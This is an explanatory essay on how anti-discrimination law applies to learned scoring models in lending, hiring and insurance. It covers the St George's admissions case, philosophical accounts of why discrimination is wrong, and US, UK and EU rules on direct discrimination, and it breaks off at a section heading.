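# Anti-discrimination law and automated decisions: how duties of fairness become constraints on learned models

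## How a learned model makes decisions about people

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and public bodies from treating people worse because of traits such as sex, age or race. In many countries it also limits rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group. Legislators wrote most of this law with human decision-makers in mind, but many of these decisions now come from learned models, which are rules for scoring or sorting people that a computer fits to past data. To apply the law to such a model, someone has to turn a duty owed to people into a constraint on a formula. Lawyers, statisticians and philosophers disagree about which constraint is right.

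The problem predates current technology. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors screened candidates and wrote code to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than a panel. *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reported that he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its gradings agreed with the panel's 90 to 95 percent of the time. From 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The school rejected most applicants at this stage, interviewing about a quarter of them and offering places to roughly 70 percent of those it interviewed.

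The panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and the program reproduced that along with everything else. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, by IEEE Spectrum's account, and being a woman cost 3 on average. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,000, may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500 applicants a year, with the same 60.)

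At the end of 1986, two senior lecturers at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's law on race discrimination. In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It chose not to serve a formal notice, and the school offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission criticised the staff as well as the code, because many had no idea what the program contained and those who did know had failed to report it. But according to *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), a junior administrator, William Evans, had raised the matter internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential.

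Franglen wrote his program's rules himself and then adjusted them until they fitted past decisions, so it was not quite a learned model. With a learned model, a computer makes the adjustments and can handle far more inputs than a person could. The logic is the same, and a learned model shares the weakness that Lowry and Macpherson pointed to in Franglen's program, which introduced no new bias but reflected the bias that already existed.

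### From past records to a decision

Let *a* stand for an applicant's protected characteristic, *x* for everything else the decision-maker knows about the applicant, *y* for the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and *d* for the decision. In lending, *y* = 1 if the applicant would repay and *y* = 0 if the applicant would default; *d* = 1 if the lender approves the loan and *d* = 0 if it refuses.

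A model learns from past cases, and some groups appear in them less often than others. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, mention data gathered through smartphone apps, which miss many older and poorer people, and data from one city that may not represent another well. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer's own files may contain few members of some group because the employer used to turn them away. Lenders, similarly, have repayment records only for people they lent to.

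Next, someone has to decide what *y* is. A firm can't look up whether a person is a "good employee", so it has to pick something it can measure, such as sales, length of stay or a manager's rating. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will disagree about the choice and that each option can affect protected groups differently. A firm that counts unbroken years of service, for example, will rank women who took maternity leave below equally able colleagues, even if its data is perfectly accurate. Often the chosen outcome is only a stand-in for the one that matters. Police forces record arrests, which depend on both crime and policing, so a model that predicts arrests reflects both.

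The problem is worst when the stand-in is a human judgement. At St George's, *y* was the panel's own grade, which did not measure how well a student would do in medicine, so the 90 to 95 percent agreement showed only that the program closely reproduced the panel's judgements. Too little data and biased labels (a label is the recorded value of *y*) can produce similar disparities, but collecting more data fixes only the first. Suresh and Guttag give an example of each. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and it improves when she adds pictures of women until the sexes balance. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier ones, and it seldom picks women. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes because the new records carry the same slanted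 ratings.

The case is harder when the records are complete and the labels are accurate. Suppose one group really does default more often because its members have had less access to steady work. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and say that it can exist even with perfect sampling and measurement. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not, so whether "bias" is the right word depends on a moral judgement. Someone who believes that the data fairly reflect people's real qualities, and that those qualities are what count, will see the same difference as a legitimate ground for unequal results, and further measurement will not settle the disagreement.

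With records and an outcome in hand, a computer searches for a function *f* that predicts *y* from *x* with as little error as possible. It picks the *f* that minimises

(1/n) · Σ J( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

where the sum runs over the *n* past cases and *J* is the penalty for a wrong prediction: in the simplest version, 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Every case has equal weight in this sum, and so a small group has little. Take 1,000 records, 50 of them from a minority. A model that gets 38 of the other 950 wrong and 10 of the 50 wrong has an overall error rate of 4.8 percent, which looks respectable. For the majority the rate is 4 percent and for the minority it is 20. A developer who checks only the overall figure will never notice.

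A single *f* can also work badly for a group because the inputs are too coarse or mean different things for different people. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. That reputation may reveal little about skill, and relying on it can cause employers to overlook many capable people in groups whose members less often attend reputable universities. Employers could look for more detailed evidence, but that costs money, while the university's name is free. In medicine, Suresh and Guttag note that the same underlying condition can present and progress differently in men and women, so a single model may not work well for either group.

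The developer also chooses whether *f* takes *a* as an input. Excluding *a* does not remove the information about it in *x*, such as the surnames at St George's.

Once fitted, the function turns a new applicant's *x* into a score, *s* = *f*(*x*). If *J* is chosen suitably, the score is an estimate of the probability that *y* = 1, written P(*y* = 1 | *x*), so a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80 percent chance of repayment.

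A score settles nothing until someone sets a threshold *t*. The lender approves the applicant if *s* ≥ *t* and refuses if *s* < *t*. The records do not fix *t*; it depends on what each kind of mistake costs and on who is counting. If a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default loses it *l*, the expected gain from approving someone with score *s* is

*s* · *g* − (1 − *s*) · *l*,

which is zero or more when *s* ≥ *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, the threshold comes out at 0.8. A public lender that also counted the harm to people it wrongly refused would set it lower. The choice can fall unevenly on groups even if the scores are good. If 50 applicants from one group and 10 from another score between 0.75 and 0.80, then raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 costs the first group 50 approvals and the second 10.

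Problems can also arise when a model is used on real applicants, and no one could have found them in the code. The people who apply this year may differ from the people in the records. Some decisions also pass through an official, and Suresh and Guttag point out that a judge who receives a risk score may interpret it in ways the developers did not expect. The decision then depends on both the model and the judge, so a test of the model alone covers only part of how the decision is made.

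### Which decisions, which traits, which laws

The computer-produced scores about people that matter most in anti-discrimination law are those used to make a *consequential decision*, which grants, refuses or prices something important to a person, such as work, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies and insurers among the users of automated decisions. Reliable counts are rare, but New York City (2026) publishes one for its own departments: 19 agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Some of that 56 percent rise may come from fuller reporting, since only 13 agencies reported any tools for 2024. A tool on the list also need not make decisions about individuals.

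A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as sex, age, race or disability, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. The list differs by country and field. For employment in the United States, the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. It does not list income or education. Much of the legal difficulty arises because an employer may generally prefer the applicant with the better degree, even though degrees are unevenly spread across groups.

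Three bodies of law apply. Anti-discrimination statutes cover direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) and, in many fields, indirect discrimination (applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without adequate justification), whatever tool the decision-maker uses. In 2024, under the previous administration, the Department of Justice and other US agencies affirmed that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. Data protection law governs the use of personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The third and newest body is legislation written for AI, which the EU and Colorado, among others, have passed.

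### What automation changes

A bank with a hundred loan officers has something like a hundred rules for assessing applications, and each officer's rule shifts with the time of day. A model replaces these with one rule for everyone. Franglen got the consistency he hoped for, which meant that the penalty for a foreign name no longer depended on which assessor handled the form. An officer's prejudice harms the applicants that officer assesses, whereas a flaw in a model affects every applicant the model scores. If a vendor sells the same model to many firms, an applicant may encounter the same flaw at more than one of them.

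The same uniformity makes it possible to test a model in a way that no human panel can be tested. In November 1986, Collier walked past an office where Evans was entering an application into the program and saw that the screen asked for the applicant's sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. He then asked Evans to enter the same candidate as female and non-Caucasian, and the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first entry would lead to an interview and the second to a rejection. The 18-point gap is exactly the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

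In the notation above, Collier held *x* fixed, changed *a*, and observed *d*. This test does not work on a human assessor, who cannot read the same file twice as if for the first time and may not know what decided the outcome. Researchers do send employers pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name, but this gives an average over many employers and seldom proves anything about one particular refusal. Looking at the school's student body would not have exposed the program either. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so by that measure St George's was one of the better schools in London.

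*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, because human decisions are opaque, often even to the people who make them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that a court can examine human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, but that this is almost certainly more expensive than examining a decision model.

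Both works attach conditions. Reading the code of a learned model does not reveal what the model will do, so an investigator needs to run it, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns that without the right safeguards detection could become harder than it is now. A model with millions of variables also takes more work to examine than a simple one. The St George's case supports this caution. Collier recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. The school then used it for four years before someone with access to the program and a reason to look ran the two entries that exposed the problem.

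Testing a model's results by group also requires a record of each person's group, *a*, even if the model doesn't use it as an input. The Commission for Racial Equality ran into the same problem. The share of minority students in a school is hard to interpret without their share among the applicants, which nobody knew at the time, so the Commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require the form to identify them.

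### A lender with 1,200 applicants

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model scores 600 applicants from group A and 600 from group B, where A and B are the two values of *a*. In group A, 120 applicants would default if they got the loan. The model refuses 84 of them and 56 people who would have repaid, and it approves the other 460 applicants. In group B, 240 applicants would default. The model refuses 168 of them and 112 people who would have repaid, and it approves the other 320.

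| | Notation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Would repay, approved | *y* = 1, *d* = 1 | 424 | 248 |
| Would repay, refused | *y* = 1, *d* = 0 | 56 | 112 |
| Would default, approved | *y* = 0, *d* = 1 | 36 | 72 |
| Would default, refused | *y* = 0, *d* = 0 | 84 | 168 |
| All approved | *d* = 1 | 460 | 320 |
| All refused | *d* = 0 | 140 | 280 |
| All applicants | | 600 | 600 |

A real lender could not fill in the whole table. It sees who defaults among the people it approved, but it can only estimate how many of the 420 people it refused would have repaid.

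## Why it may be wrong to decide by sex, age or race

In the example above, the lender approves 77 percent of group A and 53 percent of group B. Those figures alone do not show that it has wronged anyone, and neither would finding that its model uses group membership as an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026) explains that disadvantaging someone because of a trait can count as discrimination and still be permissible. The main reasons offered for why it is wrong, when it is, are that the trait is irrelevant, that nobody chose it, that deciding by it is disrespectful, and that deciding by it does a particular kind of harm. All four count against a bigoted landlord, but they lead to different conclusions when a prediction is accurate, as a good model's predictions usually are.

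### Irrelevance

A decision-maker should treat two people differently only if they differ in a way that bears on the purpose of the decision. A lender's purpose is to be repaid. An applicant's race has no bearing on that, so a lender that refuses people because of their race has no good reason to treat them differently.

Probably the most familiar argument is that sex, age and race are irrelevant to the decision, but this argument fits some ordinary cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner who would lose business by hiring staff of a certain race, because the customers are racist. Race is relevant to the owner's profits, yet refusing to hire on that ground still looks like discrimination. An employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin relies on something irrelevant, but few people would call that discrimination.

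The more serious objection comes from *statistical discrimination*, which means using a trait as evidence of something else because the two go together in the data. In the notation of the previous section, the trait *a* is statistically relevant when

P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a*) ≠ P(*y* = 1 | *x*),

that is, when learning someone's group changes the estimate even though the decision-maker already knows everything in *x*. In an unequal society this will often be so. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, grants that the generalisation behind the law may well have been sound, because Idaho in 1970 had given men more chances to gain the relevant experience.

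A defender of the argument can reply that sex was only a proxy for business experience, and that the probate court could have asked about experience directly. The more information *x* contains, the less *a* usually adds. But better evidence costs money and sometimes does not exist. A defender can also reply that the practice may create the correlation. If employers expect members of a group to lack a skill and turn them away, members of that group have less reason to acquire it, and the expectation comes true. Eidelson, who takes this point from the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos, counts this cycle among the worst effects of unequal societies. This reply identifies a harm, but the trait is still relevant to an employer who is hiring today.

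The argument that deciding by sex, age or race is wrong because these traits are irrelevant has little force against a learned model. Given enough data, fitting puts almost no weight on a trait that does not help to predict *y*, so the traits that keep substantial weight are mostly relevant.

### Responsibility

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Nobody chooses their race, sex or date of birth, so on this view a decision-maker who refuses people or charges them more on these grounds treats them unjustly. Even an accurate generalisation is no defence, because it still disadvantages people for something they did not choose, as the women of Idaho were disadvantaged for their sex.

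A trait doesn't seem to be off limits just because people didn't choose it. Universities select partly on intelligence and fire departments partly on physical strength, and people accept both. Being unchosen doesn't seem necessary either, since the law also protects some traits that people can change, including religion and, in many places, marital status.

One reply is to weaken the principle so that decision-makers need not avoid every unchosen ground, but should avoid making life harder for people who are already undeservedly worse off than others. Eidelson calls this "prioritarian regard" and accepts it, but he thinks it can play only a modest part in justifying anti-discrimination law. The principle is not specific to race or sex, and would count just as much against requiring a high-school diploma. An employer might even serve it better by hiring whoever is most productive and giving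 the extra profit to the very poorest, few of whom would have qualified for the job anyway.

With detailed data, an insurer could price people by what they do instead of by sex, age or race. But *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, warns that injustice also affects the conditions under which people choose. Its example is a poor neighbourhood with little healthy food on sale. An insurer with access to credit-card records would see what a resident bought there, but not how little else there was to buy.

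### Respect

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. In her theory, an act demeans someone if, given the society's history and conventions, it expresses that the person is of lesser worth, and if whoever does it has power over that person. An employer who dismisses a woman for being a woman demeans her. Dismissing someone for having a three-syllable surname is foolish, but it doesn't demean them, because no history gives the act that meaning. Neither the employer's motives nor the employee's feelings determine whether an act demeans. The theory is therefore easier than most to apply to a model, because a decision can be wrong under it even if nobody involved thought ill of anyone.

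A reviewer of Hellman's book in Times Higher Education objects that the theory cannot deal with newly invented distinctions. Suppose an admissions officer learns that students whose names begin with A tend to get A grades, and starts rejecting everyone else. On Hellman's view this demeans nobody, because the practice is too isolated to carry a social meaning. The reviewer points out that people easily invent new distinctions, which can quickly turn cruel. The objection matters more now than when the review appeared, because a learned model may find groupings that no society has a name for.

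Eidelson has a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurt someone or the tourist was careless, that explains the wrong. If the word hurt nobody and the tourist was neither careless nor malicious, it is hard to say what was wrong with uttering it. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that some harms exist only because of an act's conventional meaning. For example, a woman who loses her job for being a woman also loses some of her ability to see that identity as valuable. The reply seems right, but it brings the theory closer to one about harm.

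Many opinions of the US Supreme Court contain a different argument based on respect, which is that government must treat citizens as individuals and not simply as members of a racial or sexual class. People have their own characters, which they have partly made through their choices, and judging them by group is disrespectful because it ignores those characters.

Every prediction generalises. A lender that refuses someone for missing two payments is also judging them as a member of a group, in this case people who missed two payments. If generalising were disrespectful in itself, all lending and insurance would be disrespectful.

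In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson answers by changing what the duty requires. He argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives. Respecting someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how they have shaped theirs. A bar association that rejects an applicant over an old conviction, despite plain evidence of rehabilitation, fails in this duty even if it never considered race or sex.

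The answer supports the demand for individual treatment, but in a form that many who make that demand will not like. Deciding by race alone is disrespectful when a person's own record is available. This objection does not rule out considering race along with the record, because the duty is to take in more evidence and never requires leaving out evidence that is true and relevant. Eidelson goes further and argues that ignoring race can itself be disrespectful. If bias has lowered some students' marks, an admissions officer who doesn't allow for it misjudges what those students achieved.

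### Harm and hierarchy

One simple explanation is that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version that gives extra weight to harms suffered by those who are undeservedly badly off, and that counts the accumulated effect of many discriminatory acts over time. Critics object that discrimination can be wrong even when it does no harm. Suppose a sexist employer dismisses a woman who never learns why and finds a better-paid job, and no other women are affected. Most people still think he wronged her. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggests that a general rule against discrimination prevents more harm than case-by-case judgment, so breaking the rule is wrong even on the rare occasions when no harm results.

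Critics also say that one employer's contribution to a society-wide pattern is too small to matter. This objection is less persuasive when a single model decides hundreds of thousands of applications.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that there is a moral reason not to compound an injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it. An actor compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that leaves the victim still worse off. Many accurate predictors are effects of injustice, so there is a moral reason against relying on them, and greater accuracy does not remove that reason.

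In Hellman's central case, a life insurer sets a price for Amy, whose partner abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices risk accurately charges Amy more, and the abuse now costs her money as well. In another case, an employer passes over Aliyah because she lacks skills, after the state unjustly underfunded her school. The employer objects to the result of her schooling rather than the schooling itself, but Hellman thinks this is close enough to Amy's case. She also describes a lender that worries about relying on income, because discrimination has held down Black applicants' pay, and so uses machine learning to look for other predictors. The model finds credit history, health and marital status, all of which discrimination may also have affected.

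One objection is that a decision-maker rarely knows why two things are correlated. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to act on a correlation grows stronger as injustice becomes a more likely explanation for it.

Eidelson's objection is harder to answer. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. She has suffered little racial injustice, so the decision has almost none to compound, yet it seems just as troubling. He concludes that something else disturbs people in Hellman's cases, such as the extra burden on people who are already badly off, or the appearance that the decision-maker is comfortable profiting from injustice. Hellman does not claim that compounding is the only wrong, so she could answer that explicit sorting by race usually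 demeans as well, but compounding would then explain less of what is wrong with these decisions.

Eidelson's own argument concerns the future effects of selection. Inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race, because expectations become self-fulfilling, disadvantage concentrates in segregated neighbourhoods and networks, and stigma weakens others' sympathy. Where this pattern already exists, selecting people accurately on merit will reproduce it. This is a reason to restrain accurate selection, even by an employer who knew for certain who would do the job best. Imperfect predictions make the problem worse, because members of a disadvantaged group who would excel tend to look less like past high performers, so a model will miss more of them.

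Sophia Moreau, a legal philosopher, argues in *Faces of Inequality* (2020) that discrimination can be wrong for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. It can deepen a group's subordination. It can deny people a good that they need to take part in society as equals. It can also take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to live or work without having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback each time. Some critics reply that all three reduce to subordination, since a trait becomes a constant worry only for people who are treated badly because of it nearly everywhere. Moreau answers that each wrong can occur without the others.

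### An accurate insurer and a young man

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of 20-year-old men and women. In a year, 12 of every 100 men and 6 of every 100 women make a claim, and the average claim is $5,000. The expected cost is $600 for a man and $300 for a woman, and, leaving overheads aside, the insurer charges those amounts. If it could not use sex and knew nothing else about its customers, it would have to charge everyone $450.

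The young man has no complaint under the irrelevance argument, because sex predicts claims, even though 88 of every 100 men pay $600 and never make one.

He can reasonably object to being charged more for his sex and age, since he chose neither. But a single price of $450 makes each woman pay $150 towards the men's claims, and she did not choose her sex either. Luck egalitarians would do better to ask for prices based on how people drive. Even that may not satisfy them, because a taste for risk can also be unchosen.

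On Hellman's account of respect, the higher premium probably does not demean him, because the stereotype of the reckless young man has not marked men as inferior. On Eidelson's account, whether the premium is disrespectful depends on what else the insurer considers. If the man has driven for two years without an accident, or has agreed to carry a device that records his speed and braking, and the insurer charges $600 regardless, it has ignored how his own choices have shaped him as a driver. If he passed his test last week, the insurer has little evidence of those choices to consider.

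The arguments from harm are weakest for the young male driver. Young men's crashes are not explained by past injustice, and men are not a disadvantaged group whose position higher premiums would worsen. The extra cost might keep a poor man from a job he can reach only by car, but then the problem is his poverty. Amy's insurer used the same kind of calculation, just as accurately, but Hellman concludes that it should charge her the ordinary rate and spread the cost over all its customers. She recognises that an insurer doing this alone would lose business to its rivals, so a law may be needed to make them all do it. According to a 2015 article that she cites, 42 US states had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

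None of the four arguments makes a strong case against charging young men more, although a 2011 EU court ruling led to a ban on pricing insurance by sex. The best defence of such a ban may be one like Arneson's. Insurers allowed to price by sex will also do so where women lose out, as with pensions, which cost more for people who live longer. A flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires someone to decide which surcharges are demeaning or unjust.

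### Age and race

The insurer also charges the young man for being 20, and this seems to trouble people less. People don't choose their age any more than their race, but everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. If an insurer adds $200 a year to the premium of every driver aged 17 to 24, everyone who drives throughout those years pays $1,600 extra. A racial surcharge of $200 a year over 50 years of driving would cost one group $10,000 per person and the other nothing. If we should compare people's whole lives, the responsibility argument is much weaker against charging by age than by race.

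A rule based on age treats people equally over a lifetime only if it stays in place long enough for them to take their turn on both sides of it. If a new screening model rejects a 58-year-old worker in 2026, that worker never benefited from it at 25, because the model did not exist in 1993. Some burdens also fall too late in life for people to recover from them. Age can also combine with other traits. Hellman's book opens with a state that refuses driving licences to people under 16 and a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. The licence rule affects everyone at some point, but the hiring practice affects only women.

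Age is relevant more often than race, as the licence rule shows, so the irrelevance argument rules out fewer uses of age. The respect arguments still apply. A firm that assumes a 60-year-old applicant cannot learn new software, despite her recent certificates, ignores her record just as it would if it judged her by race, and the assumption may well demean her. The harm arguments apply in part. Older workers who expect rejection may stop training, which makes the expectation come true. But children do not inherit their parents' age, and most families include people of several ages, so the disadvantage does not build up across generations as it does with race.

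### Disparities that nobody intended

Suppose the lender's model never received group membership and nobody at the firm thought about it, but the approval rates were still 77 and 53 percent. The irrelevance argument applies only if some input doesn't serve the lender's purpose. It would count against a minimum height for a job in which height makes no difference, but it gives no reason to object to an accurate model. The responsibility argument applies equally to every refused applicant with an unchosen disadvantage, whether in group A or group B, so it gives no reason to compare the groups.

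The idea of respect fits indirect discrimination poorly, because nobody sorted people by group, and Hellman says that unintended disparities are far less likely to demean. Moreau tries to extend the idea by treating indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence. A decision-maker who could have noticed that a rule was shutting out one group, and could have avoided this without undue burden, has failed to give those people's interests equal weight. On this view, much depends on what a lender knew or should have found out. A lender that has seen its results by group and does nothing is more at fault than one that had no way to break them down.

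The argument from compounding injustice covers many but not all unintended disparities. It applies to a diploma requirement where the state has underfunded some children's schools, but not to the minimum height for prison guards that the US Supreme Court considered in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), since no injustice made women shorter than men. Eidelson uses this case to support his own argument, which covers both rules because each keeps a disadvantaged group out of good jobs. He still doubts that "discrimination" is the right moral word for a disparity nobody intended. But he thinks the law has good reason to restrict such rules in order to open up opportunities, whether or not the employer has wronged anyone personally.

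In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) finds that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain why some standard cases of direct discrimination are wrong, but that all three explain the wrong of indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well. He thinks any single explanation is very unlikely to succeed.

### Two aims for the law

Legal theorists have drawn two aims from these arguments. *Anti-classification* means that decision-makers should not sort people by the protected characteristic. Its American supporters, who often call it colour-blindness, rely mainly on the arguments from irrelevance and respect for individuals, though Eidelson denies that respect supports it. *Anti-subordination* means that decision-makers should not deepen a group's existing disadvantage. It rests on the arguments from harm and hierarchy, and the legal scholar Owen Fiss gave an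 influential statement of it in 1976.

For a model, anti-classification is a restriction on inputs. If *f* takes both *x* and *a*, it requires that

*f*(*x*, A) = *f*(*x*, B) for every *x*,

so that changing an applicant's group and nothing else leaves the score as it was. The simplest way to guarantee this is to withhold *a* altogether. Collier's two entries at St George's were a test of exactly this property, and the program failed. Anti-subordination concerns results. It requires someone to compare P(*d* = 1 | *a* = A) with P(*d* = 1 | *a* = B) and to ask what the difference does to the group that comes off worse.

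A model can satisfy anti-classification without satisfying anti-subordination, and the reverse. A lender whose model does not take *a* as an input meets the anti-classification requirement whatever its approval rates are. The insurer that charges young men more violates that requirement, but a supporter of anti-subordination would have little reason to object. Anti-classification protects both men and women, whereas anti-subordination protects only the disadvantaged group. American employment law on age is closer to anti-subordination, since it does not protect a 25-year-old whom an employer thinks too young.

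Equal results do not show equal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out and approval rates match. Some members of the group still lose out because of their membership, while others gain from it.

Anti-subordination also does not simply mean equal approval rates. Eidelson considers a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If the loans left them worse off than before, the concern about group disadvantage would favour the stricter criteria. The lender in the example faces the same problem, because most of the group B applicants it refused would default if it approved them all. A slightly lower threshold for group B might do more good than harm, but to apply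 it the lender would have to use each applicant's group in the decision, which anti-classification forbids.

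## Direct discrimination: keeping the characteristic out of the decision

*Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call *disparate treatment*, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The ban on it is the law's main expression of anti-classification and the duty that translates most easily into a constraint on a model. The difficult words are "because of", which American and European courts read somewhat differently.

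### What "because of" means

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained this phrase with the *but-for test*, which involves changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If an employer would have kept a worker had she been a man, her sex is a but-for cause of her dismissal. It need not be the only cause. An employer who dismisses a woman for lateness but forgives late men has dismissed her because of both her lateness and her sex.

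The test is stricter under some statutes than others. Under Title VII, a worker can also win by showing that the characteristic was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision without it, though the court can then order fewer remedies. The federal statute on age discrimination at work has no such provision, and since *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) older workers have had to prove but-for causation.

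American courts also say that disparate treatment requires intent, but this does not mean malice. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that the policy discriminated on its face, even though its motive was kind. By the same reasoning, an employer whose hiring model takes sex as an input and scores women lower for it cannot defend itself by saying it meant no harm. Intent is harder to prove when the stated criterion is neutral, because the worker then has to show that it hides the true reason.

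In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, and EU law has much the same definition. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, stress that a British claimant does not have to prove a hostile motive or any intention to discriminate. In the leading case, Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free at its pool, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. Although the council only wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct discrimination in 1990, because James would have got in free but for his sex.

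There are few defences to direct discrimination. A US employer can argue that a characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job, but never for race. British law has similar exceptions for particular jobs but no general defence that the discrimination was justified. Sargeant and Magnusson quote Lady Hale, a Supreme Court judge, who said in a case about a Jewish school's admissions that however good the reasons, "the law admits of no defence". Age is the main exception. A British employer may treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and EU law has a similar rule. British lenders and insurers may also use age to price risk.

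### Blindness as a constraint

*Blindness* is the constraint that a model does not receive the protected characteristic as an input. It guarantees that

*d*(*x*, *a*) = *d*(*x*, *a*′) for every *x* and for all values *a* and *a*′,

which is the anti-classification equation from the previous section, written for the decision instead of the score. A but-for test checks this equation for one applicant. Blindness makes it true for all of them.

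A model can break the rule in scoring every woman but change the decision for only a few. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.80 or more, and its model subtracts 0.03 from every woman's score. Women who would otherwise have scored 0.83 or more still get a loan, and those who would have scored below 0.80 would have been refused anyway, so only those in between lose a loan because of their sex. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, every woman it approves may pay more.

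According to Sargeant and Magnusson, British law does not generally prohibit knowing or considering a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination occurs when the characteristic is the reason for less favourable treatment. They say computer scientists, following an American focus on inputs, have wrongly advised developers simply to delete the characteristic. They think a model might lawfully use it if this improved accuracy and left nobody in a protected group worse off.

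That leaves less room than it seems to, because if a model responds to *a* at all, some pair of people who are alike in every other way will get different scores, and the one with the less favourable score has a complaint unless both get the same decision. Their other warning, which matters more in practice, is that deleting the characteristic does not protect a decision-maker who uses another input that corresponds exactly to it, as pension age did at the Eastleigh pool.

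### Why accuracy is generally no defence

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension that pays a woman the same monthly amount costs more to fund. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore took almost 15 percent more from its female employees' pay for their pensions. Nobody in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) disputed the statistics, but the Supreme Court ruled against the department because Title VII protects individuals. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they had paid the higher contributions without getting the longer pension.

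Sargeant and Magnusson describe the British position in similar terms, saying that direct discrimination is unlawful even if the groups truly differ in risk, ability or merit. This makes a model less accurate when *a* carries information that *x* does not, because a blind decision-maker has to use P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability averaged over the groups, even though P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a*) would predict better. The insurer in the previous section would have to charge its 20-year-old men and women the same $450.

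A court applying a flat ban does not consider how much accuracy the decision-maker loses. Legislators have already decided whether to accept that loss, and they have sometimes decided differently for different characteristics.

### Regulation B: age may count, but only in one direction

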